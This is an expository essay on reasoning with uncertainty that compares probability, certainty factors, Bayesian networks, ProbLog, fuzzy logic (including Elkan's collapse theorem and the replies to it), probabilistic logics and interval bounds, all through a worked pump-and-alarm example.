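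In *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), Heckerman and Horvitz take another example from Kim and Pearl. Mr Holmes hears from a neighbour that his burglar alarm is sounding, and starts for home. Then the radio reports an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm, so the alarm becomes much weaker evidence of a burglary. One can still express this in rules by writing a separate rule for each combination of observations. But Heckerman and Horvitz point out that if Holmes had to infer the earthquake from many small clues, the number of rules would grow exponentially with the number of clues.

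Certainty factors have the same fault as the rules for "and" and "or" in the pump example, though they are a different method. Each step uses only the numbers passed to it, with no information about how their sources are related. Elkan reported that people working with a group of expert systems at IBM had independently reached this conclusion from practical experience.

### Where the distribution comes from

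All this assumes that somebody has the probabilities of the worlds, but the shortcut was attractive because nobody had them. Probabilists can derive them from fewer numbers in several ways, and the answer depends on which way they choose.

Henderson, Simmons and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Logic for Multi-source Heterogeneous Information Fusion*, used the simplest assumption, independence, to get a single answer where Nilsson's method leaves a range. They write every sentence as an "or" of atomic statements or their negations, find atomic probabilities that fit the given ones, and compute the query from those. The pump sentence becomes "not A, or B". Each letter occurs only once, so the product rule is valid and gives 0.88. In a test on 200 randomly generated sets of sentences, the method's probabilities for the atomic statements were off by about 0.04 on average.

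Maximum entropy is the other standard default. With only a and b given, it leads to the same weights as independence, but the two can differ when the expert supplies other numbers. Suppose "P" and "if P then Q" each have probability 0.7. The two worlds where P is true then have weights 0.4 (with Q) and 0.3 (without Q), and the remaining 0.3 belongs to the two worlds where P is false. Nilsson's maximum-entropy calculation divides it equally, which gives Q a probability of 0.55. Independence requires Q to be as likely without P as with it, so Henderson and colleagues get 0.571. Either method gives all equivalent wordings of Q the same probability, but that probability depends on the method, and the axioms don't favour either one.

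In a Bayesian network, which Heckerman and Horvitz call a belief network, the structure comes from an expert instead of from a default. The expert draws an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another, and each missing arrow represents an assumption of independence. In Mr Holmes's case, arrows run from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm", from "alarm" to "phone call", and from "earthquake" to "radio report". The expert then supplies one probability each for the burglary and the earthquake, four for the alarm (one for each combination of its causes), and two each for the call and the report. These ten numbers determine the probabilities of all 32 worlds, which would take 31 numbers without the independence assumptions. If Holmes remembers that it is April Fools' Day and that his neighbour owes him a prank, only the probabilities for the phone call need to change.

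For the pump and the alarm, a network doesn't reduce the number of probabilities needed, but it does require the expert to supply the right third one. If the alarm sounds in 90 per cent of failures, the expert would add that it sounds on 27.5 per cent of nights when the pump works, which keeps its overall probability at 0.4. Both wordings then get the correct probability of 0.98.

Probabilistic logic programs combine this with ordinary logical rules. ProbLog, an extension of the programming language Prolog, is among the simplest. As *Probabilistic Logic Programming Languages* explains, the programmer lists some facts with probabilities, and each world includes or omits each of these facts, independently of the others. Logical rules settle what else is true in each world, and the probability of a query is the total weight of the worlds where it holds. In the standard example, Bob has flu,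 which makes him sneeze with probability 0.7, and hay fever, which does so with probability 0.8. There are four worlds:

| Flu causes sneezing | Hay fever causes sneezing | Weight | Bob sneezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | yes |
| no | no | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | no |

Bob sneezes with probability 0.56 + 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.94. The product rule for "or" also gives 0.94, because the two causes are independent here. If a programmer enters the pump and the alarm as facts with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4 and writes a rule for each wording, both queries return 0.88 because they are true in the same three worlds.

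ProbLog requires only the listed facts to be independent, so events that follow from them can depend on each other. To model the better alarm, a programmer can list three facts: the pump fails (0.2), the alarm would detect a failure (0.9), and the alarm would go off without one (0.275). Two rules then define when the alarm sounds. The three facts give eight possible worlds, in which the failure and the alarm are no longer independent, and both wordings get a probability of 0.98.

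A critic can fairly reply that the numbers still rest on assumptions. If the alarm is useful, 0.88 is wrong even though both wordings give it. Any distribution over the worlds, even a bad one, guarantees that the wordings agree. The probabilist's advantage is that the assumption is stated in one place, where an engineer can examine and dispute it. The min/max rules instead rely on an assumption that no engineer chose and that changes from one step to the next.

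### Losses that nobody notices

The sure-loss argument also has a weakness. The engineer thinks each of her bets is fair, but she may not know that they pay out in the same worlds, so she may be uninformed rather than irrational.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) separates three premises of these arguments. The first links a degree of belief to a fair price for a single bet and determines the price of several bets together. The second is mathematical and connects incoherent beliefs with a kind of bad decision, such as accepting a guaranteed loss. The third is the norm that it is irrational to make decisions of that kind if one can avoid them.

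People can disagree about how to price several bets together. An engineer who has just bought the first bet might see that adding the second would guarantee a loss and decline it, although she would have accepted either bet alone. The philosopher David Christensen tried to avoid this problem by removing the bookmaker from the argument. In his version, degrees of belief justify regarding certain bets as fair, whether or not anyone makes them, and beliefs are defective if the bets they justify guarantee a loss. For equivalent statements, the objection is that the engineer has put two prices on the same thing. But someone who denies that a bet on one wording is the same thing as a bet on the other will not be persuaded, so the argument relies on much the same premise as Cox's.

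Whether she could have avoided the loss depends on the equivalence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists versions of the axioms that give probability 1 to the truths of propositional logic, to all logical truths, or to all necessary truths. The morning star and the evening star are both Venus, and many philosophers regard that identity as necessary. Under the last version, an ancient astronomer who put different prices on "the morning star is a planet" and "the evening star is a planet" would have faced a sure loss that only observation, not careful thought, could have revealed. A guaranteed loss is therefore not enough to show that someone is irrational.

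The pump sentences require only the weakest version, since a four-row truth table shows in a minute or two that they are equivalent. An engineer who has time to draw the table and still gives them different prices has made a mistake by any standard. With forty atomic statements, the table would have more than a trillion rows, and it is much harder to argue that a person who misses an equivalence, or a bookmaker who hopes to exploit it, could simply have checked.

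## The view that degrees of truth follow a different logic

Suppose everyone knows that Ann is 1.75 metres tall. People may still hesitate to call her tall, and a more precise measurement would not help, because they are unsure whether the word "tall" applies to that height. Fuzzy logicians express this with a degree of truth. They might give "Ann is tall" a degree of 0.5, in which case "Ann is not tall" also gets 0.5.

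A probability of 0.5, such as John Doe's chance of having survived the plane crash, differs from a degree of truth because a phone call from him would raise it to 1. In *Fuzzy logic and probability*, a 1995 conference paper, Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013) insist on distinguishing how true a vague statement is from how strongly someone believes a statement that is simply true or false.

The coin example ruled out compositional rules for probabilities because the probabilities of two statements don't show whether the statements are true in the same possible worlds. A degree of truth describes a single world, in which people may already know every relevant fact, so this obstacle doesn't arise. This doesn't show that any compositional rule is correct. Hájek and colleagues claim only that degrees of truth allow such rules, not that they require them.

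A classical truth table covers only the cases in which each atomic statement is completely true or false. Two classically equivalent statements match in all of those cases but can still differ when one of their parts is half true, so a fuzzy logician sees no mistake in giving them different numbers.

### Elkan's theorem

Elkan attacked this position in a prize-winning 1993 conference paper, arguing that an apparently reasonable version of fuzzy logic "collapses mathematically to two-valued logic". In 1994 the magazine *IEEE Expert* printed a revised version of the paper with fifteen responses and his reply.

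Elkan defines fuzzy logic by four postulates about t(A), the degree of truth of a statement A. The first three are the min/max rules, and the fourth is that t(A) = t(B) if A and B are logically equivalent. Elkan's theorem is that if "not (A and not B)" and "B, or (not A and not B)" count as logically equivalent, then for any two statements A and B, either t(B) = t(A) or t(B) = 1 − t(A).

Elkan's proof uses eight inequalities, one for each way of swapping or negating A and B, to exclude all other values. Grouping the inequalities gives a shorter proof. Let a and b be the degrees of truth of A and B.

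1. The first wording gets max(1 − a, b). The second gets max(b, min(1 − a, 1 − b)).
2. If a is smaller than both b and 1 − b, then 1 − a is larger than both. The first wording gets 1 − a and the second gets something smaller. In every other case the two values agree. So the postulates require a to be at least min(b, 1 − b).
3. The equivalence holds for any statements, so "not A" can replace A. Hence 1 − a must also be at least min(b, 1 − b), and so must min(a, 1 − a).
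4. Swapping A and B gives the same inequality in the other direction. So min(a, 1 − a) = min(b, 1 − b), which means that b is either a or 1 − a.

(Elkan's own inequalities miss the case where one value is exactly 0.5, but the conclusion holds there too.)

All statements therefore share just two values, v and 1 − v, which need not be 0 and 1. If every atomic statement had a value of either 0.3 or 0.7, so would every compound, and the two numbers would just be labels for "false" and "true". But if any statement is completely true, the values must be 1 and 0. If "Ann is tall" had a value of 0.5, so would every other statement, including "Ann is 1.75 metres tall". The general collapse theorem covers many more rules than min and max, but Elkan's theorem requires only this one equivalence.

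### The replies in *IEEE Expert*

Only two respondents, George Klir and Bo Yuan, disputed the mathematics. They objected that the theorem states one equivalence while the proof uses eight. For a single pair of statements A and B, with truth values a and b, the equivalence requires only that b is no larger than a, or that a and b add up to at least 1. That excludes a = 0.2 with b = 0.4 but allows the reverse. Elkan answered that he meant a schema, in which any statements can replace A and B. Logical equivalences normally work that way, so the theorem stands, although he could have worded it more clearly.

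Most of the argument was about the fourth postulate. Dubois, Prade and Smets wrote that nobody had seriously proposed classical equivalence for fuzzy statements, apart from a few mistakes in a literature of more than 10,000 papers. According to Enrique Ruspini, the postulate came from a general description of fuzzy logics by Brian Gaines, who had left the meaning of "equivalent" open. Ronald Yager thought Elkan had the definition backwards. Logicians usually call two statements equivalent because they have the same truth value in every case. If the cases include all degrees of truth, the fourth postulate is true by definition and has no further consequences. It causes a collapse only if someone uses the equivalences of classical logic, which considers only true and false.

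Several respondents also identified exactly where the two wordings differ. Under the min/max rules, "not (A and not B)" always has the same value as "not A, or B", while the other wording always has the same value as "(not A, or B) and (B or not B)". The extra condition, "B or not B", is the law of excluded middle. It is always true in classical logic, so it makes no difference there, but it may not be completely true when B is vague.

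The pump example shows the effect when its statements are vague. Let A be "the pump is noisy", with degree of truth 0.2, and B be "the alarm is loud", with 0.4. Then "not A, or B" gets 0.8 and "B or not B" gets 0.6. Joining the two with "and" gives the smaller value, so adding "B or not B" lowers the result from 0.8 to 0.6.

The table shows which classical equivalences always hold under the min/max rules, with the values for this example.

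| Classical equivalence | Values here | Always holds? |
|---|---|---|
| "A and A" and A | 0.2, 0.2 | yes |
| "not not A" and A | 0.2, 0.2 | yes |
| "A, or (A and B)" and A | 0.2, 0.2 | yes |
| "not (A and B)" and "not A, or not B" (De Morgan) | 0.8, 0.8 | yes |
| "B, or (not A and not B)" and "(B or not A) and (B or not B)" (distribution) | 0.6, 0.6 | yes |
| "A or not A" and a certain truth (excluded middle) | 0.8, 1 | no |
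| "A and not A" and an impossibility (non-contradiction) | 0.2, 0 | no |
| "not (A and not B)" and "B, or (not A and not B)" | 0.8, 0.6 | no |

Elkan accepted that his equivalence depends on excluded middle. But he argued that anyone who gives up that law must also give up many equivalences that look nothing like it, and may then use one by accident when rewriting a set of rules. He cited Hamid Berenji's remark that engineers turn "if A, then if B then C" into "if A and B, then C" to save computing time. That change is harmless if "if" is the material conditional, because the min/max rules give both forms the value max(1 − a, 1 − b, c).

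An engineer can also test a rewriting by drawing a truth table with a third value, 0.5, next to 0 and 1. If two statements match in every row, the min/max rules give them equal values for all degrees of truth. The two wordings fail this test in the row where A is completely false and B is half true, which gives them 1 and 0.5. Dubois, Prade and Smets used this row as their counterexample.

B. Chandrasekaran thought it formally reasonable to abandon classical equivalence, but doubted that people could work comfortably with a system in which equivalence is fuzzy. Nader Vadiee and Mohammad Jamshidi proposed such a system. Under their definition, if "Ann is tall" is true to degree 0.5, it is equivalent to itself only to degree 0.5.

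Elkan also wrote that the remaining equivalences allow only restricted reasoning. Dubois, Prade and Smets answered by citing R. C. T. Lee's 1972 result on resolution, a standard method of automated proof. From "A or B" and "not A, or C", resolution derives "B or C". Lee showed that if both premises have degrees of truth above 0.5, the conclusion's degree of truth lies between theirs. So a long chain of such steps need not weaken the conclusion, as long as every premise stays above 0.5.

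Elkan also argues that rejecting excluded middle is not enough to prevent the collapse. Excluded middle is not a law of intuitionistic logic, in which asserting a statement requires a proof of it. But "not (not A and not not A)" is a law there, and the min/max rules give it the same value as "A or not A", so requiring it to have the value 1 again restricts A to the values 0 and 1. Ruspini replied that this shows only that fuzzy logic is neither classical nor intuitionistic.

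### Other rules and shorter proofs

Some fuzzy logics keep excluded middle but drop the rule that "A and A" has the same value as A. In one of them, if two statements have values a and b, "and" gives a + b − 1 (or 0 if that is negative) and "or" gives a + b (or 1 if that is more than 1). "A or not A" then always gets 1, and "A and not A" always gets 0. But when A has the value 0.2, "A and A" gets 0. The two wordings still get different values, 1 and 0.8.

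Trillas and Alsina (2001), in *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered*, studied when the two wordings get equal values under more general fuzzy rules. Some combinations of rules make them equal. If "and" multiplies the values and "or" adds them, up to a maximum of 1, the first wording gets 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 and the second gets 0.4 + 0.48 = 0.88. The two also agree for all other values of a and b. However, these rules violate one of De Morgan's laws, because "A or B" gets 0.6 while "not (not A and not B)" gets 0.52.

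Bělohlávek and Klir (2007), in *On Elkan's theorems*, gave much simpler proofs and used them to argue that Elkan's claims were unwarranted. A short proof makes the cause of the collapse easier to see. In classical logic "A and not A" is equivalent to "B and not B", because neither can be true. Requiring equal values for them gives min(a, 1 − a) = min(b, 1 − b). Elkan knew of this shortcut but preferred his longer equivalence because someone might swap its two wordings in practice, while the two sides of the short one are unrelated.

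### Half true and half likely

De Silva and Attikiouzel attacked the min/max rules more directly with their crash example, in which "John Doe is both dead and alive" comes out half true. Fuzzy logicians have a good reply, based on the distinction between truth and uncertainty. "John Doe is alive" has a degree of truth of either 1 or 0, although nobody knows which. In both cases the minimum for "dead and alive" is 0, as it should be. The 0.5 measured ignorance, so the program should never have put it into the min/max rules. With Ann, 0.5 is a degree of truth, and people do say "she is tall and she isn't" about borderline cases, so a value of 0.5 for that sentence is at least not absurd.

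But the same reply means that fuzzy logicians can't defend the min/max rules in the original pump example. The pump either fails tonight or keeps working, and the alarm either sounds or stays silent, so 0.2 and 0.4 are probabilities and the probabilists' objections apply in full. Fuzzy logicians can still defend the rules when the numbers are degrees of truth, such as 0.8 for "the pump is noisy" and 0.6 for "the alarm is loud".

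Elkan doubted that the distinction was well defined. He asked whether "around 1.80 m" is imprecise in the same way as "tall". He also suggested that the degree of truth of "1.80 m is tall" might be the probability that people would call someone of that height tall, given no other information. If so, the min/max rules fail for vague statements too. If half the population calls Ann tall and the other half calls her not tall, "tall and not tall" should get 0 because nobody calls her both, but the min rule gives it 0.5. Fuzzy logicians therefore need to explain what their numbers measure, beyond pointing out that height is a matter of degree.

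In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine raised a similar problem that doesn't involve probability. He considered a blob on the border between red and pink, so that "it is red" and "it is pink" are each half true. Fine held that "it is red and it is pink" is false, because the two colours exclude each other, while "it is red and it is red" is no more false than "it is red". As with the coin, a compositional rule has the same inputs in both cases, so it can't give both answers. A defender of the min/max rules has to say that the blob is both red and pink to some extent, a conclusion some people don't find absurd.

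In *Elkan’s ‘Paradox’ and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk rejects Elkan's argument but thinks that fuzzy logicians still have to give a positive reason for using their rules to model vagueness or uncertainty.

### The probability of one statement as the truth of another

Hájek and colleagues combine probabilities and degrees of truth in one system. For each true-or-false statement A, they add a new atomic statement, "A is probable". This statement is vague, because a probability can be more or less high, and they set its degree of truth equal to the probability of A. If the probability that the pump fails is 0.2, then "it is probable that the pump fails" is true to degree 0.2, although "the pump fails" is still either true or false.

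The word "and" can join two statements about probability or appear inside one. Suppose the pump fails with probability 0.2 and the alarm sounds with probability 0.4. "It is probable that the pump fails, and it is probable that the alarm sounds" joins two vague statements, so a compositional rule applies and gives min(0.2, 0.4) = 0.2. "It is probable that the pump fails and the alarm sounds" is a single atomic statement. Its degree of truth is the probability that both happen, which is 0.08 if the two events are independent. Someone who applies a compositional rule to the second sentence has confused it with the first.

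For the vague statements, Hájek and colleagues use a logic devised by Jan Łukasiewicz, in which "if X then Y" gets 1 − x + y, or 1 if that is more than 1. Four groups of axioms connect "probable" to probability:

- Every axiom of classical logic is probable to degree 1.
- If "if A then B" is probable, then if A is probable, B is probable.
- "Not A is probable" has the same degree as "it is not the case that A is probable".
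- "A or B is probable" has the same degree as "if (if A is probable, then A and B is probable), then B is probable".

The last axiom expresses the addition rule. If A has probability 0.2, B has 0.4 and both together have 0.08, the inner "if" has the value 1 − 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.88. The outer "if" then has the value 1 − 0.88 + 0.4 = 0.52, which is also what the addition rule gives (0.2 + 0.4 − 0.08).

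Hájek and colleagues proved that degrees satisfy these axioms exactly when they come from a probability function. The first two groups of axioms make classically equivalent statements equally probable, so the two wordings about the failing pump can't differ in probability. Hájek and colleagues also proved that, for a given set of assumptions, the limit of the degrees to which one can prove "A is probable" is the lowest probability of A that fits those assumptions. If the only assumptions are 0.2 for the pump and 0.4 for the alarm, that limit is 0.8 for both wordings.

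However, the construction does not bring back the shortcut, because someone still has to specify how the pump and the alarm are related.

### Probabilities over other logics

Hájek and colleagues keep classical logic for the statements inside "it is probable that". Other logicians change that logic as well. Basu and Jain (2026), in *Paracomplete Probabilities*, use a definition of probability that works for any logic. It has four conditions:

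1. A theorem of the logic has probability 1.
2. A statement from which everything follows has probability 0.
3. If Y follows from X, then Y is at least as probable as X.
4. P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y).

If X and Y follow from each other, the third condition makes them equally probable. Basu and Jain note that this holds whichever logic is used. Probabilists can therefore still require equivalent statements to have equal probabilities, but the choice of logic determines which statements are equivalent.

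In a paracomplete logic, the law of excluded middle can fail. Basu and Jain read the values 1 and 0 as the presence and absence of evidence, and there may be no evidence for either A or "not A". Their logic has a special symbol for missing evidence, and it is a theorem that A holds, "not A" holds, or evidence about A is missing. The probabilities of A and "not A" can then add up to less than 1.

*Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, 2026) reports an argument for such probabilities by Brian Weatherson, who worked with intuitionistic logic. Someone with little evidence either way may reasonably have a low degree of belief in both a statement and its negation. For example, a person who knows nothing about the crash might give 0.1 each to "John Doe is alive" and "John Doe is dead". If she treated these as fair prices for $1 bets, a bookmaker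 could buy both from her for $0.20 and collect $1 once the facts came out. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if a bet pays out on proof and the proof may never arrive.

In intuitionistic logic, "not (A and not B)" follows from "B, or (not A and not B)" but not the other way round, so the second wording may be less probable than the first. This does not justify the estimates of 0.688 and 0.6. The engineer gave "not A" a probability of 0.8 and "not B" 0.6, so by the fourth condition "not A and not B" has a probability of at least 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. It can't be true together with B, which has a probability of 0.4, so the second wording has a probability of at least 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, just as in classical logic. The same calculation works in Basu and Jain's logic, where contradictions also have probability 0. To get a lower number, the engineer would have to stop using 1 − a for "not".

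The alternative is to let contradictions have a positive probability. Borja Macías and colleagues build on Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn's four-valued logic, meant for a computer that collects reports from imperfectly reliable sources. The computer may have a report that a statement is true, a report that it is false, both, or neither. De Morgan's laws and distribution hold in this logic, but excluded middle and non-contradiction do not. As under the min/max rules, the two wordings differ by the condition "B or not B".

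The product rules are exactly right for one situation of this kind. Suppose four independent sources may report that the pump failed (with probability 0.2), that it worked (0.8), that the alarm sounded (0.4) and that it stayed silent (0.6). The reports then support the first wording with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.688. Subtracting 0.192 in the last step was a mistake for a real alarm, but it is correct here because the computer can have reports that the alarm sounded, that it stayed silent and that the pump worked. The probability of having all three is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192. The min/max values of 0.8 and 0.6 also fit this logic if the four reports overlap as much as their probabilities allow.

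So 0.688 can be correct as a probability about reports. It implies a 24 per cent chance of contradictory reports about the alarm and another 24 per cent chance of no report at all. It doesn't help an engineer who wants to know whether the pump will fail without the alarm sounding.

Borja Macías and colleagues use a six-valued logic with an operator that marks the information about a statement as reliable. Excluded middle and non-contradiction hold again for any statement with this mark. If the engineer is certain that her information about the alarm is reliable, "B or not B" has probability 1 and the two wordings must be equally probable. Their probabilities can differ only if reports about the alarm can conflict or go missing, which she can check by inspecting the sensors.

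## The view that the answer should be a range

The probabilities 0.2 and 0.4 do not determine how often the pump fails while the alarm stays silent. Giving a single probability for the two wordings therefore requires an extra assumption, such as independence. An engineer with no grounds for such an assumption can give a range instead.

Researchers have proposed two different ranges, which are easy to confuse. The *compatible range* contains every probability a statement could have, given what the engineer knows about its parts. The *rewriting range* contains every value that a fixed set of rules gives to the statement's equivalent wordings. In the pump example, the compatible range is 0.8 to 1, but the rewriting range under the min/max rules is 0.6 to 0.8.

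### Every probability the statement could have

George Boole worked on the compatible range in the 1850s. In 1965 Theodore Hailperin showed how to find it by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum when limits are placed on other sums. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (2025) notes that Hailperin's work extended the old limits on "and" and "or" to any combination of atomic statements.

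In the pump example, the unknowns are the probabilities of the four possible worlds:

- p₁: the pump fails and the alarm sounds.
- p₂: the pump fails and the alarm stays silent.
- p₃: the pump works and the alarm sounds.
- p₄: the pump works and the alarm stays silent.

The engineer's two numbers give p₁ + p₂ = 0.2 and p₁ + p₃ = 0.4. The four unknowns must add up to 1, and none can be negative. Both wordings are true in every world except the second, so the sum to minimise and maximise is p₁ + p₃ + p₄.

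| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Probability of either wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.8** |
| Largest | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | **1** |

Ceberio, Kreinovich and colleagues explain in *Interval-Type and Affine Arithmetic-Type Techniques for Handling Uncertainty in Expert Systems* that such problems reach their extremes where as many unknowns as possible are zero. Only two cases here qualify, and both are in the table. In one, the alarm never sounds when the pump fails, and in the other it always does. The statement's wording makes no difference, because the calculation uses only the worlds where the statement is true.

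The method also handles chains of "if" statements. *A Brief Tour of Logic and Optimization* (2019) gives "A" a probability of 0.9, "if A then B" 0.8 and "if B then C" 0.4, then uses linear programming over eight worlds to find a range of 0.1 to 0.4 for C. The upper limit is 0.4 because "if B then C" is true whenever C is, so C can't be the more probable of the two. In Nilsson's smaller example, where "P" and "if P then Q" both have probability 0.7, Henderson and colleagues find a range of 0.4 to 0.7 for Q. The maximum-entropy answer, 0.55, and the answer that assumes independence, 0.571, are both values within that range.

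Even vague extra knowledge narrows the range. *Probability bounds of logical expressions* documents a computer function that accepts inequalities as well as exact probabilities. If the engineer knows only that the alarm catches at least half of all failures, then p₁ is at least 0.1 and the answer must lie between 0.9 and 1. If she knows that it catches exactly 90 per cent, the answer must be 0.98.

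### Applying the limits step by step

A program can avoid listing the worlds by applying the limits for "and" and "or" at each step and passing a range, instead of a single number, to the next.

| Statement | Range |
|---|---|
| A and not B | 0 to 0.2 |
| **not (A and not B)** | **0.8 to 1** |
| not A and not B | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| **B, or (not A and not B)** | **0.4 to 1** |

These ranges are safe because the limits at each step hold however the two parts are related. But the ranges still depend on the wording. The lower limit of 0.4 for the second wording is correct only in that the probability is never below it.

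Disagreement between ranges does much less harm than disagreement between single numbers. The estimates 0.88 and 0.688 can't both be right, but the ranges 0.8 to 1 and 0.4 to 1 both contain the true probability. Someone who has both ranges can keep the overlap, which here is 0.8 to 1.

Ceberio and colleagues show how much wider than necessary the range can be. If A and B each have probability 0.6, then "(A and B), or (A and not B)" gets a range of 0.2 to 1, although it is equivalent to A and so has a probability of exactly 0.6. They compare this with a known problem in arithmetic. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does 1 − x, and multiplying the two ranges gives 0 to 1 for x(1 − x). But x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.25, because one factor shrinks as the other grows.

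Their remedy is to record how each intermediate statement relates to the earlier ones. For the pump, the program would store that "B" and "not A and not B" can't both be true. It could then add their probabilities, 0.4 for "B" and 0.4 to 0.6 for "not A and not B", and get 0.8 to 1 for the second wording as well. Recording pairs of statements doesn't always remove all of the excess. Recording triples does, because a triple can include a compound statement and the two parts that define it. However, using all of this information at once can take a very long time.

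### Every value that some rewording would produce

Burhan Turksen, an industrial engineer in Toronto, arrived at ranges for another reason. Turksen (1986), in *Interval Valued Fuzzy Sets Based on Normal Forms*, treated the connectives themselves as vague. A compound statement then gets an interval of degrees of truth, even if the degrees of its parts are exact. The ends of the interval come from two standard wordings:

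- The *complete disjunctive normal form* lists the rows of the truth table where the statement is true. Each row becomes an "and" statement that mentions every atomic statement or its negation, and "or" joins these together.
- The *complete conjunctive normal form* excludes the rows where the statement is false. Each of these rows becomes an "or" statement that is false only in that row, and "and" joins these together.

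The pump statement is true in three rows, so its disjunctive form is "(A and B), or (not A and B), or (not A and not B)". It is false only in the row where A is true and B is false, so its conjunctive form is "not A, or B". The min/max rules give the disjunctive form max(0.2, 0.4, 0.6) = 0.6 and the conjunctive form max(0.8, 0.4) = 0.8.

Turksen (1993), in *Interval Valued Fuzzy Sets and Fuzzy Connectives*, pointed out that such intervals contain the values given by several rival fuzzy definitions of "if". For degrees of 0.2 and 0.4, an early definition of Zadeh's gives 0.8 and one by Willmott gives 0.6, which are the two ends of the interval. Turksen also cited experiments by Zimmermann and Zysno, in which people's use of "and" matched no single rule but fell somewhere between the usual rules for "and" and "or". These results give some support for treating "and" as vague, but Turksen acknowledged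 that there were no such experiments for "if", the connective in the pump example.

Zuo and colleagues, including Turksen, proved that no other wording gets a min/max value outside this interval. Their proof for the lower end has three steps:

1. De Morgan's laws, double negation and distribution leave min/max values unchanged. They can turn any wording into a series of "and" statements joined by "or", with the same value as before.
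2. Take any row where the original statement is true. At least one of these "and" statements is true there, and the complete form's entry for that row contains all of its terms and perhaps some more.
3. Adding terms to an "and" statement can only lower its minimum. So no entry in the complete form has a higher value than the wording one started with, and neither does the largest entry.

For example, "not A, or B" gets 0.8 from "not A" alone. In the complete disjunctive form, "not A" appears only together with B (0.4) or "not B" (0.6), so no term has the value 0.8. A symmetric argument proves the upper limit.

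The paper contains two errors that could mislead a reader. It defines the conjunctive form by the assignments that make a statement true, when it should use those that make it false. Following this definition literally would turn the pump statement into its negation, "A and not B". The paper also prints the lower limit for a conjunction as min(a + b − 1, 0) instead of max(a + b − 1, 0). For the paper's example values of 0.3 and 0.4, the printed formula gives −0.3, although Zuo and colleagues use the correct limit of 0.

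Under the product rules, the normal forms no longer give the lowest and highest values. They give the pump statement about 0.675 and 0.88, but repetition can move a value much further. Joining ten copies of "the alarm stays silent" with "and" lowers its value from 0.6 to about 0.006. The rewriting range is therefore the whole interval from 0 to 1. Zuo and colleagues proved this for every continuous, strictly increasing rule for "and", and likewise for "or", whenever the statement doesn't already have a value of 0 or 1. They concluded that the range makes no sense for such rules.

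### Why the two ranges differ

In the pump example, the compatible range and the min/max rewriting range share only the value 0.8. The rest of the rewriting range is lower and cannot contain the correct probability. No rewording produces the higher values in the compatible range, including 0.88, which is correct if the pump and the alarm are independent.

The spread between wordings does not measure how little the engineer knows, as the table shows.

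| What the engineer knows | Compatible range | Min/max rewriting range |
|---|---|---|
| A has 0.2 and B has 0.4 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| The same, and the alarm catches 90 per cent of failures | 0.98 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| A has 0.5 and B has 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, she has learned enough to know the probability exactly, but the rewriting range hasn't changed, because it depends only on the probabilities of A and B. In the third row, every atomic statement and every negation has the value 0.5, so the min/max rules give 0.5 for every wording. The probability could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, which is the widest compatible range this statement can have.

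Turksen could reply that the interval measures vagueness in the word "if", not ignorance about the pump. That position is coherent, but it means the interval should not guide anyone who needs a probability. Turksen also suggested choosing a representative value, such as the mean, and reporting the spread around it. For the pump, the mean would be 0.7, which is lower than the probability can be.

Errors in the expert's numbers can make the interval still harder to interpret. Nguyen and Walker (1995), in *Interval Fuzzy Data Processing*, list experts' doubts about their own numbers and the lack of a unique rule for combining them as separate reasons for using intervals. Zuo and colleagues extended their min/max result to inputs that are themselves ranges. If the probability of A is between 0.15 and 0.25 and that of B between 0.35 and 0.45, the disjunctive form gets 0.55 to 0.65 and the conjunctive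 form 0.75 to 0.85. The overall interval, 0.55 to 0.85, is 0.3 wide, with 0.1 coming from the expert's imprecision and 0.2 from the choice of wording. Someone who sees only the final interval can't separate the two.

### Requiring fewer equivalences

*Is the Success of Fuzzy Logic Really Paradoxical?* (Nguyen, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, 1996), a response to Elkan, uses ranges as truth values, allowing any interval between 0 and 1. Two statements are then equivalent only if they get the same interval whatever intervals their atomic statements have. An exact number counts as an interval of zero width, so two statements that differ for exact numbers, such as the two pump wordings, are still not equivalent.

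Some pairs of statements that always get the same value from exact numbers can also get different values from intervals. One such pair is "the pump is noisy and not noisy" and the same statement followed by "and the alarm is loud or not loud". With exact degrees of truth, the min/max rules give the first statement at most 0.5 and the added condition at least 0.5, so the addition never changes the minimum. Now suppose nothing is known about the noise, so "noisy" gets the interval 0 to 1, and "loud" is exactly half true. The first statement then gets 0 to 1, but the longer one gets 0 to 0.5.

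An engineer can check this stricter equivalence mechanically. In *Propositional Fuzzy Logics*, Gehrke, Kreinovich and Bouchon-Meunier report that the check takes 4ⁿ steps for n atomic statements, compared with 3ⁿ for exact min/max values. That is 16 steps instead of 9 for the pump and the alarm, and about a million instead of 59,049 for ten atomic statements. They want such checks because every extension of classical logic to more truth values breaks some classical equivalences, and people need to know which ones break to judge whether the losses are acceptable. Giving up "young or not young" as a certain truth may be reasonable, for instance, but other losses are harder to defend.

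The stricter definition rules out rewritings that would change a fuzzy system's answers. It doesn't help with the original pump, where the numbers are probabilities and the engineer still needs the compatible range.

### Ranges too wide to use

The main objection to compatible ranges is that they can become too wide to guide a decision. Suppose a machine has twenty components, each of which works with probability 0.95. If nothing is known about how their failures are related, the probability that all twenty work could be anything from 0 to 0.95. Assuming independence would give 0.36. Stepwise limits can be even wider. *Belief Maintenance in Bayesian Networks* (2013) makes this criticism of INFERNO, a 1983 system that applies limits locally and produces ranges that include inconsistent values.

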